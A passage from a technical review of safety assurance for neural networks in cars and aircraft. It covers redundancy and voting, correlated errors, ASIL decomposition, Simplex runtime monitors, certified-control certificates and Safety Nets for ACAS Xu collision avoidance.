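Duplication made the researchers' program take 2.1 times as long, about as expected for two multiplications and a comparison. The absolute times are a poor guide to a finished product's speed, because Python is very slow at individual multiplications and the researchers intend to build the method into a programmable chip. If only the edge filter needs protection, the duplicated work is also about a 96th of what they timed. But the octagon check alone would have to run almost 60 times as fast to keep up with 30 frames per second.

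They call these results preliminary and conclude that the approach is feasible but needs optimisation. They report no fault-injection experiments, so there is no measured detection rate to compare with those of the other protections.

### What the reliability guarantee covers

The guarantee in the paper's title covers the execution of the protected part. Each duplicated operation either produces two matching results or is repeated, and the system reports an error if the fault persists. Matching results can still be wrong. If a bit flip in memory has changed a weight to 1.7×10^38, both multiplications use that weight and agree. A permanently defective multiplier that performs both calculations can also produce the same wrong product twice. The system therefore still needs error-correcting memory, and preferably separate circuits for the two calculations.

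The guarantee does not cover the learned classification. The octagon check can reject a false "stop sign" result, for example when a soft error in an unprotected layer causes the network to misclassify a round sign. But if the network misses a real stop sign, the check has nothing to confirm, and the car may drive through the junction. The check can also add misses, because it could reject a correctly recognised sign if a branch hides two of its corners.

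Doran and Veljanovska mention earlier work that found that protecting only some layers does not guarantee reliable execution. Their design avoids part of this objection because it guarantees only the path that the octagon check needs. A soft error in any later layer can still turn "stop sign" into another class. Checksums or range limits on those layers would catch many such errors with much less overhead than full duplication, but Doran and Veljanovska did not test their design with either addition.

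## Voting among several networks

Running one network twice can expose hardware errors but not learned errors. To catch those, engineers need a second network that makes mistakes on different images.

### Why engineers duplicate channels

A channel is a complete path from input to output, such as a sensor with its processor and program. Safety engineers duplicate channels because physical parts usually break at different times. If two sensors fail independently, each in one hour out of 10,000, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

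This multiplication is wrong if there are common-cause failures, in which several redundant channels fail at once for the same reason. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

A voting rule combines the channels' outputs. In two-out-of-two voting, the system accepts an answer only if both channels give it, and otherwise outputs "undecided". In majority voting, usually two out of three, it accepts any answer that at least two channels give. If each network errs on 1% of images, independently of the others, the rules give

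| Arrangement | Wrong answers | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1% | Never |
| Two out of two | At most 0.01% | About 2% |
| Two out of three | At most 0.03% | Only if all three differ |

Two-out-of-two voting suits systems that can safely stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the slat and flap control, and backup procedures let the aircraft land safely. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes such a safe state exists, whereas an automated vehicle has to keep operating after a fault. Majority voting can still produce an output when one network is wrong, but the vehicle must run three networks on every frame.

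Voting doesn't catch misclassifications if the networks are identical. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, showed one image to a trained network 10,000 times and got the same scores each time. Two copies would therefore agree on every image, including those they misclassify, unless there was a hardware error.

### Two digit classifiers that err together

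Doran and Reif then tested networks that differ from one another. They trained small binary networks, which store each weight and intermediate value in one or two bits, on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Two convolutional variants differed only in whether each intermediate value had one bit or two. These two misclassified 0.42% and 0.49% of 10,000 test images. With two-out-of-two voting, the pair was right on 99.33%, wrong on 0.21% and undecided on 0.46%.

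If the errors were independent, both networks would err on 0.42% × 0.49% of the images, or about 0.002%. The pair would give a wrong answer even less often, because both networks would also have to choose the same wrong digit. The measured rate of 0.21% is about a hundred times the 0.002% figure.

Used alone, the two networks misclassified 42 and 49 images. The published percentages imply that both were wrong on 24 images and gave the same wrong digit on 21 of them. If their errors were independent, the expected number of joint errors would be 0.2. Voting still made half as many errors as the better network alone, but it left 46 images undecided, and for 43 of those, one network or the other was correct.

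Pairs that included a fully connected network gave these results:

| Pair | Wrong alone | Wrong together | Undecided | Joint errors if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional | 0.42%, 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.46% | 0.002% |
| Fully connected and convolutional | 1.60%, 0.42% | 0.19% | 1.58% | 0.007% |
| Two fully connected | 1.60%, 1.51% | 1.12% | 0.73% | 0.024% |

Replacing one of the two convolutional networks with a fully connected one, a very different architecture, gave almost no additional protection. Wrong answers fell only from 0.21% to 0.19%, while undecided ones more than tripled. The fully connected network misclassified 25 of the 42 images that the remaining convolutional network got wrong, about as many as the network it replaced had.

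Doran and Reif also added the scores of the two convolutional networks and chose the digit with the highest total. This gave the right digit for 99.63% of images, better than either network alone. But this method always gives an answer, so the other 0.37% were wrong, compared with 0.21% under two-out-of-two voting.

In another test, Doran and Reif trained two copies of one convolutional design on separate halves of the training images. Summing the two networks' scores gave 99.57% accuracy, compared with 99.58% for a single network trained on all the images. They consider this approach promising, but the pair used twice the computation of the single network for about the same accuracy. They do not report how often both networks misclassified the same image.

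Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that one convolutional network had misclassified and rotated them by about 340 degrees (20 degrees in the other direction). The network then recognised ten of them. A working system could not easily use this, because it would have to identify which images needed rotating. Rotating an 8 that was already recognised correctly was generally harmless only up to about 10 degrees.

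### Why the errors coincide

Some images are hard for every network. A badly written 4 may look more like a 9 than like most of the 4s in the training set, so any network trained on that set is likely to classify it as a 9. Networks trained on the same images can also learn the same shortcuts, such as using grass to recognise cows. If the people who labelled those images systematically overlooked pedestrians behind windscreens, every network would learn to overlook them too.

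Variation in difficulty is enough to create dependence, even if developers train the networks separately. Let θ be the probability that a newly trained network misclassifies a particular image. For two networks whose training has nothing else in common,

```
P(both err) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ
```

Errors are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every image is equally hard. If networks instead err 40% of the time on the hardest 1% of images and 0.1% of the time on the rest, the average error rate is 0.5%. Independence would then predict that two networks err together on 0.0025% of images, but the formula gives 0.16%, which is 64 times as many. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) trace this kind of reasoning to Eckhardt and Lee, who applied it to conventional programs.

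Developers could in principle avoid the problem by choosing networks that tend to fail on different images. If θ differs between two designs, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be zero or negative.

### Programs written separately

Voting among differently designed channels predates its use with neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same requirements, and the system votes on their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment, which ran a million more.

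The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not to the requirements. They caution that they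 tested only one small application and that their result does not show N-version programming never works.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They generated 69 programs using five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the acceptance tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much too large when the points lie almost in a line.

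Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting works well against one unusually bad channel but much less well against a mistake that most channels share.

### Different architectures, training data and sensors

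Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how far networks can be made to differ. They used the Pearson correlation of errors, which is 0 if two networks err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same images. (For Doran and Reif's two convolutional networks, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.53.)

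Gottschalk and colleagues classified handwritten characters, small photographs and three-dimensional digits. Even when the networks had different training data, architectures and starting weights, the correlation stayed close to 0.60. A special loss function could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different two-dimensional view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a simple imitation of different sensors, lowered the correlation more efficiently. The resulting groups still performed far worse than independence would predict.

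The correlation matters so much because redundancy is supposed to reduce the amount of testing. If two channels each fail with probability *p* per hour and their failures have correlation ρ, then

```
P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)
```

For a target of 10^-9 joint failures per hour, with each channel tested separately and an overall confidence of 95%, this gives

| Correlation | Failure rate allowed per channel | Failure-free hours needed per channel |
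|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2×10^-5 | 117,000 |
| 0.01 | 10^-7 | 37 million |
| 0.1 | 10^-8 | 370 million |
| 0.6 | 1.7×10^-9 | 2.2 billion |

If the channels are independent, a fleet of a hundred vehicles could log the test hours for one channel in about seven weeks, but with a correlation of 0.6, each channel needs nearly the 3 billion hours required for a single system. The 0.6 figure comes from small classification tasks and may not hold for driving, but even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the required testing by more than 300.

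Developers would also have to prove that the correlation is low. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such extreme reliability. Developers would again need billions of hours of testing to measure joint failures that occur once in a billion hours.

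Object detectors need different voting rules because each one reports a list of boxes. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares three. The affirmative rule keeps a box if any detector reports it, the consensus rule if at least half do, and the unanimous rule only if all do. For emergency braking, the affirmative rule misses the fewest pedestrians but keeps every detector's false alarms. The unanimous rule removes most false alarms but discards a pedestrian if even one detector misses them.

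They tested these rules on images from a driving simulator. Their measure of shared errors counts objects that every detector missed and false boxes that every detector reported. A single detector erred on 19.4% of objects. Adding a second detector with a different architecture reduced the shared errors to 9.6%, and using five different detectors reduced them to 4.4%. Running the first detector on several cameras reduced them less, to 15.5% with two cameras and 9.7% with five. The cameras were all of the same type and at most 1.2 metres apart, so these results are weak evidence about combining a camera with radar or lidar.

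Architecture alone is a poor guide to how many errors two detectors will share. Nagao and Machida conclude that similar architectures share more errors, and two versions of the YOLO detector did share 15.6%, compared with 7.1% for FCOS and SSD, the lowest of the 21 pairs. But the highest figure, 15.8%, came from SSD and a YOLO version, which are different designs.

Detectors that share fewer errors can still do worse together than the best of them does alone. The best single detector scored 0.588 in mean average precision, the usual overall measure for detectors. All five together scored 0.563 under the affirmative rule, 0.559 under the consensus rule and 0.410 under the unanimous rule. Four detectors under the consensus rule scored 0.609, slightly better than the best single one. Voting rules don't identify which detector is right, so adding a weak detector can make the result worse.

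### A runway-sign classifier for DAL C

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, argued that two networks together could meet a higher assurance level than one. Their system finds and reads airport signs with a forward-facing camera. In the version they studied, it can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without clearance. They assign this function to DAL C. They had already argued that a single network could meet DAL D. Under their approach, two dissimilar DAL D networks and a comparator together meet DAL C.

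They made the networks differ in several ways:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes places to look |
| Main network | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks. The design also requires separate types of hardware and separate people to verify each network.

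The comparator passes on the first network's output if both networks report the same class and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it must be at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can pass with slightly less than half of each overlapping the other. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. They did not derive it from the number of wrong outputs the comparator would let through.

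They then examined 23 objectives that DAL C adds to those of DAL D. They considered 14 met directly and four met by testing the trained model instead of the final code on the aircraft's hardware. They used the architecture to justify the remaining five. Those five include tracing requirements and achieving structural coverage, the steps that fail for neural networks. They argued that an assessor can accept less insight into each network because the other would reveal its errors.

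That holds only if the networks seldom make the same error, and the paper does not report how often they do. The two data sets come from different simulators but follow the same list of three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, so neither network would learn about a condition missing from the list. The networks also share a camera, so dirt on the lens affects both. The table that links images to these requirements covers 552 images. Even if the networks made no joint errors on those images, the 3/*n* rule would only show a joint error rate below about 0.5%.

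The researchers did the compliance analysis themselves, and no authority has certified the system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the system as evidence that conventional assurance can accommodate machine learning up to DAL C in selected applications, but adds that standard methods are insufficient at higher levels.

### Splitting an ASIL between channels

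Car makers can similarly use ASIL decomposition, which splits a strict requirement between redundant components that must each be able to achieve the safety goal alone. Kirchner and colleagues want to use it for their transformer. Under ISO 26262, engineers can split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one developed under ordinary quality management. A maker might therefore hope to develop two pedestrian detectors to ASIL B instead of one to ASIL D.

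*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if the components are not sufficiently independent, both requirements keep the original ASIL, and the maker has to develop both detectors to ASIL D. Engineers check independence with a dependent failure analysis, in which they look for any single cause that could make both components fail, such as a shared power supply or a faulty compiler, and show how the design prevents or controls it.

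For two networks, this list should also include the training images, the labelling instructions and any pretrained weights that both started from. Engineers can check that two power supplies are separate by inspecting the wiring, but separate data sets don't give the same assurance that networks will fail independently, because a grey coat against a grey wall may be hard for any network that relies on a camera.

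The decomposition rules also leave out the failure that matters most here, when both detectors work as designed but miss the same pedestrian, because ISO 21448 covers that hazard instead. The 2019 paper proposes extending dependent failure analysis to such shortcomings. Otherwise, a manufacturer could satisfy the rules for splitting an ASIL without estimating how often both detectors miss the same pedestrian.

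## Monitors and fallback systems around an untrusted network

If one component meets the whole ASIL D requirement, developers do not have to prove anything about the other, which can be a neural network. They assume that the network may output anything at any moment, and they seek certification for the components around it. These are a runtime monitor, which checks the network's inputs or outputs during operation and can reject them, and a fallback, which takes over when the monitor rejects something. Both can be ordinary programs, so an assessor can trace requirements to their code.

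### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, the standard design of this kind, predates its use with neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor switches between it and a simple, conventional safe controller, which can do little more than stabilise or stop the machine.

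The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while there is still time to prevent an accident. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 6.7 metres to stop, so switching when it is 5 metres from a wall is too late. Engineers therefore calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the safe controller can always keep the machine out of danger, and the monitor switches before the machine leaves that region. If the calculation is right, the machine stays safe whatever the network outputs. The rule that capped the goal distance for O'Brien and colleagues' robot was a simpler safeguard of this kind, without a second controller.

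*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example from aviation. The aircraft's main controller optimises the flight over a wide range of conditions, while a second, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier design.

### A pendulum and a rover

Neural networks usually run under a large operating system such as Linux, with many third-party libraries, unpredictable delays and security vulnerabilities. A monitor on the same system could crash along with the network. Nesti and colleagues therefore divided one chip into two parts with a hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating systems that gives each part its own processor cores, memory and devices. The network runs in one part. The other runs the monitor and the safe controller and has sole control of the safety-related sensors and the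 motors, so the network can only send it proposals through a shared channel.

Their first machine was a rotary inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. Two angles and two angular velocities make up its state **x**. The researchers approximated the recovery region by an ellipsoid, with a matrix *P* that they calculated in advance:

```
xᵀ P x < 1
```

The monitor checks this value every two milliseconds and switches to the safe controller when it reaches 1. It returns control to the network only once the value has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. It also switches to the safe controller if Linux delivers no new output in time. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, leaving little margin. After a hard push, the pole drifted towards falling under the network's control. The safe controller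 took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

The guarantee is incomplete because one bad command could move the pole out of the true recovery region between two checks. A monitor that predicted the next state would prevent this, but the researchers left prediction out to save computing time and because the problem never occurred in their experiments.

The second machine was a rover that drove through about 20 metres of corridor. Its network steered using three lidar distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. The monitor used the same three distances to define zones around obstacles. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the next, and in the innermost zone it stopped the rover until a person released it. When somebody threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, one lidar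 cycle. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved more, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it reached the end without a collision.

The side zones were smaller than a cautious design would require because larger ones would have kept stopping the rover needlessly in a corridor two metres wide.

The experiments show that the isolation and the switching work, but they barely test perception. The pendulum's network had 769 parameters and the rover's had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Neither was convolutional, and the rover used its camera only to find a printed code at the end of the corridor. The results also come from individual runs, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

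### Finding obstacles for the monitor

The pendulum's sensors measure its angles directly, but a car needs a program to work out from camera or lidar data that a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a standard Simplex design duplicates the controller but not this program. If the program is a network and it misses a pedestrian, the monitor receives data showing an empty road and calculates, correctly for that data, that driving on is safe.

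Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own, simpler perception program but rejected the idea. They think a conventional monitor cannot be simple enough to verify while also preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions and avoiding unnecessary interventions. For example, snowflakes reflect laser pulses just as solid objects do. If the monitor brakes whenever a tenth of the lidar points ahead are close, heavy snow will stop the car on an empty road, yet the monitor will miss a motorcycle that covers less than a tenth of the points. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses. An algorithm that recognises snow would help with both problems but make the monitor harder to verify.

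Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, are more optimistic. Their monitor has its own lidar detector, a conventional algorithm that follows each column of points upwards from the road. Where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees, it treats the rest of the column as an obstacle. From the angles of the laser beams they derived a guarantee of the form

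```
detected if   height ≥ a · distance + b
```

with constants *a* and *b* that depend on the lidar and its mounting. No one can derive such a line for a neural network.

The detector doesn't classify objects, because a car can avoid a collision by detecting which space is occupied, whatever occupies it. Bansal and colleagues cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian after the perception system changed its classification of her and then disregarded her.

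The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather recordings from the self-driving company Waymo, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. The remaining ten were all of one vehicle, which the algorithm had detected but split into pieces. By this count the algorithm missed no obstacles, which is a good result, though successive frames are not independent trials.

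### A braking example

The monitor has to detect an obstacle far enough away for the car to stop. If the car travels at speed *v*, the brakes act *L* seconds after the obstacle comes within detection range, and the car slows at a rate *a*, the detection distance *D* must satisfy

```
D ≥ v · L + v² / (2a)
```

Bansal and colleagues simulated a car approaching the rear of a parked car, 0.75 metres high, with braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. They calculated a maximum safe speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That corresponds to guaranteed detection at only about 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. They then removed the obstacle from the network output that the monitor received, to simulate a missed detection. Below the maximum safe speed, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the first moment. Above it, there were more collisions, though some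 cars still stopped, partly because false alarms had made them brake early.

A delay of 0.01 seconds is too short for a real car. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, notes that a monitor has to allow for delays in sensing, computing and actuation. In Bansal and colleagues' measurements, the monitor's programs alone took up to 0.048 seconds. If the total delay is half a second, a car at 60 km/h travels 8.3 metres before the brakes act and another 18.5 while braking, 26.9 in all. If the obstacle is detected at 21 metres, the car hits it at about 34 km/h. At 50 km/h the car needs 19.8 metres and stops 1.2 metres short of the obstacle.

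The same formula gives the highest safe speed for other distances. The figures for haze and fog use Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb that the lidar's range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog.

| Guaranteed detection distance | Delay 0.01 s | Delay 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m (the lidar's full range) | 139 km/h | 127 km/h |
| 21 m (rear of a car, clear air) | 64 km/h | 52 km/h |
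| 10 m (haze) | 44 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 1 m (dense fog) | 14 km/h | 6 km/h |

In dense fog, the guarantee holds only at walking pace. Even in clear air, it covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away. If a child runs into the road ten metres ahead, the monitor will brake, but there is no proof that the car will stop in time.

### Certificates from the main system

Jackson and colleagues address the perception problem with an architecture called certified control, which relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For each action it proposes, the main system sends the monitor a certificate containing the action, some sensor readings chosen as evidence and, where needed, an interpretation, such as the position of the lane lines. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system cannot invent readings, although it can leave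 some out. If the certificate fails the check, the monitor blocks the action and the car stops.

The main system selects lidar points in rows across the lane to show that it is clear. Each point is evidence of a clear path, because the laser beam must have reached it without hitting anything on the way. For example, a beam that leaves a scanner 2 metres above the ground and meets the road 40 metres ahead is 1 metre high at the 20-metre mark, so that spot must be free. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points reach from one edge of the lane to the other and from bottom to top, and that the gaps between neighbouring points stay below a limit. If the largest gaps are 20 centimetres in both directions, any object in front of the points that is more than 20 centimetres wide and tall would have blocked at least one beam.

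The main system can now remove snowflakes with an algorithm of any complexity. If it wrongly removes the points on a real obstacle, it leaves a hole in the grid and the monitor rejects the certificate. An error in the snow filter can cause a needless stop, but it cannot hide an obstacle larger than the permitted gaps. The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the program that filters the snow and assembles the certificate has 2,162. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the check correctly, and used an automatic prover to confirm the argument about gaps for up to about 100 points.

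The researchers tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti to simulate falling snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. They then altered the filter so that it also removed plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The test car did not yet sign its lidar readings. In separate timing tests, the fastest method signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

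A second certificate, for lane lines, contains the camera image and two curves. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and correctly spaced, and that the image shows an edge or a bright line along each one. Jackson and colleagues ran this check on real drives recorded with openpilot, a driver-assistance program that finds lanes with a convolutional network. The monitor caught several instances of wrong lane lines, which openpilot then corrected by itself within a few seconds.

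The monitor also raised false alarms, rejecting certificates when the right-hand line had faded or when cars queuing at traffic lights hid the markings. Jackson and colleagues do not report how often each happened, so their experiments can't show whether the car would stop once a month or several times per trip. They suggest that self-driving cars may require better road markings. The check was also slow. It took 0.18 seconds per image on a laptop, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 3 metres.

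Perception systems can also mistake other bright lines for lane markings. In one dashcam video, a Tesla almost drove into a concrete barrier, apparently because its software took reflected sunlight for a lane line. Jackson and colleagues recreated the scene with one line of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform. Their monitor detected the false line because the combined certificate had to include lidar points showing that both lines lay on the ground. But the monitor relied on the main system for the position of the ground and had no evidence that it was correct, so the safety argument again depended on a complicated, unverified program.

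### When stopping is a hazard

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks per hour. If one in 100,000 is a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily about every three hours, and on a motorway the driver behind may not react in time. Developers could require two alarms in a row. That removes isolated errors but adds a tenth of a second to the delay, and it doesn't prevent repeated false alarms where a line is faded for 200 metres. A certificate can also fail because of a bug in the main system when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop when the software has failed, but they admit that this is harder to defend when the intervention is itself risky.

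Unnecessary stops are a much smaller problem for a robot arm, which delivers its workpiece late, than for a car, which may be left standing in a motorway lane. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, added several safeguards to a learned motion planner for a robot arm and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios in which a worker reached into the arm's workspace. *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) reports that every safeguard raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and that all of them together raised it further. The safeguards also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have finished safely alone. The institute considers the lost productivity acceptable but publishes no rates.

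*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with Perception Simplex, tries to reduce the needless stops. According to the paper, the earlier design can slow a car substantially even when the network makes no mistakes, and its only emergency response is a full stop. In the new design, the monitor first reports which limit the main system's proposal violates and requests another. It overrides the main system only if the second proposal also fails, so the car might steer around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it.

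The new monitor may also use the lane lines that the network finds. Safety standards normally forbid this because an unverified output could corrupt the verified part of the system. The 2026 paper describes the use as safe under certain conditions, and gives the example of a lane detector that neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. But the two detectors can still fail together because they use the same sensors. Low sun, for example, could shift the detected lane to the left and cause the obstacle detector to miss a stopped car in the same frame. The monitor might then dismiss that car as being in the next lane.

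An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so if the monitor rejects the camera's view of the runway, the fallback has to keep flying the aircraft, either by going around or by landing with other guidance. At 70 m/s on a 3-degree glide path, the aircraft sinks 3.7 metres per second and reaches the ground from a height of 60 metres in about 16 seconds. Going around requires fuel and a source of position independent of the camera, and it only postpones the landing. If fog caused the rejection, the monitor may reject the next approach as well. The 777's second controller is a better model for this fallback than a car's emergency brake because it keeps the aircraft flying, but it replaces the control laws, not the pilot's view of the runway.

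### Free space and pedestrians

Both lidar methods use reflected beams to confirm that a space is empty, which is much easier than checking what fills it. Jackson and colleagues note that a paper bag and a rock leave the same hole in a certificate, so the car brakes for both. Thin objects can fit between the lidar points and go undetected. The monitor also depends on its own sensor, and Bansal and colleagues note that extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can make a lidar fail.

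A monitor that ignores object classes can detect an obstacle already in the vehicle's path, but it cannot anticipate which objects might move into the path. A driver slows down for a child on the pavement but not for a litter bin of the same size. To confirm the network's answer "child", the monitor would need a specification of a child in terms of sensor readings, which nobody can write. For some other networks, a monitor can use a stored table of correct answers in place of a specification. A monitor checking for a child could use the network's uncertainty score, but that score is often low when the answer is wrong.

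Traffic rules raise the same difficulty. A lidar certificate can correctly show that a junction is empty even when the light is red. A certifier could accept a verified monitor as evidence that the car will not hit a parked van at 50 km/h in clear weather, but evidence that the car stops at red lights would still have to come from tests of the network.

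## Networks checked against a known correct answer

Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the few tasks for which engineers have written down the right answer for every case. ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft, gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its seven inputs include the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advisory. Its designers divided all possible encounters into a grid. At each grid point, they used a model of how aircraft move to score each advisory, and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the encounter in the table and gives the advisory with the best score.

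The table is a complete specification, but it takes up more than 2 GB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the system needs at least 4 GiB of memory to run, while a current flight-management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about 3 MB (*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2020).

The ACAS-Xu networks only approximate the lookup table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the table. The networks agreed with it at 92% to 99% of the points where the table's advice is "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of the points where its advice is to turn.

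Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that these cannot rule out faults in a network. The paper's verification tool proved chosen properties of some of the networks, for example that the network advises a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Such proofs do not show whether a network agrees with the table everywhere else.

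### Storing the network's mistakes

A Safety Net combines a network with a list of its mistakes. Developers run the network at every grid point, compare its answer with the table, and store each point where the two differ, along with the correct advisory. In operation, the program searches the stored points first and uses the network only if it finds no match.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems, a horizontal one that advises turns and a vertical one that advises climbs and descents.

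| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks were trained and tested on the same data, the full set of grid points. There are no unseen cases, so the aim is to memorise the data. This would be a serious mistake for a pedestrian detector, which has to handle scenes that were not in its training data. EASA's demand for a bound on generalisation is also easy to meet, because the network and its list of corrections together make no errors at any grid point. A badly trained network would give the same guarantee, but with a longer list of corrections.

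Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB table, but that table belongs to a much larger system. The horizontal version, for instance, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. It has about 2.2 million grid points, and the vertical version has about 36.5 million. A regular grid doesn't need stored coordinates, so at one byte per advisory the complete tables would take up only about 2.1 and 34.8 MiB, less than the two Safety Nets do.

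The vertical system is so large mainly because each stored correction takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would shrink the whole system to 20 MiB. They say that a full-scale version would be considerably larger than their demonstration, and nobody has yet shown how much memory it would save.

### Between the grid points

An intruder is seldom exactly at a grid point, so the program rounds its position to the nearest one. In the horizontal system, neighbouring bearings on the grid are 9 degrees apart, and the largest distances are spaced 8,000 feet apart, so the program treats an intruder 51,000 feet away and 4 degrees to one side as if it were 48,000 feet away and straight ahead. The guarantee covers only the advisory for the rounded position, which may not suit the real one. The original system interpolates scores between grid points, so it might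 give a different advisory.

Rounding inputs to a grid makes the network itself fully checkable, because it never receives an input between grid points (Jia and Rinard, 2021, *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*). Jia and Rinard ran a similar collision-avoidance network at all 860,672 of its grid points in 0.9 seconds, whereas a conventional verifier took 171 seconds to analyse one property. If developers run this check on the aircraft's own processor, it also covers any rounding errors in the arithmetic. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which rounding to the nearest grid point still gave effective advisories.

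*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) presented the first Safety Net, which checked the network's behaviour between the points directly. According to Christensen and colleagues, it divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes with edges at grid values. Formal verification tools then checked whether the network's advisories throughout each box were consistent with the table. If the tools could not confirm this, the box went into the stored table. The guarantee is stronger, but the study covered only encounters at fixed speeds in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation.

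### The same table without a network

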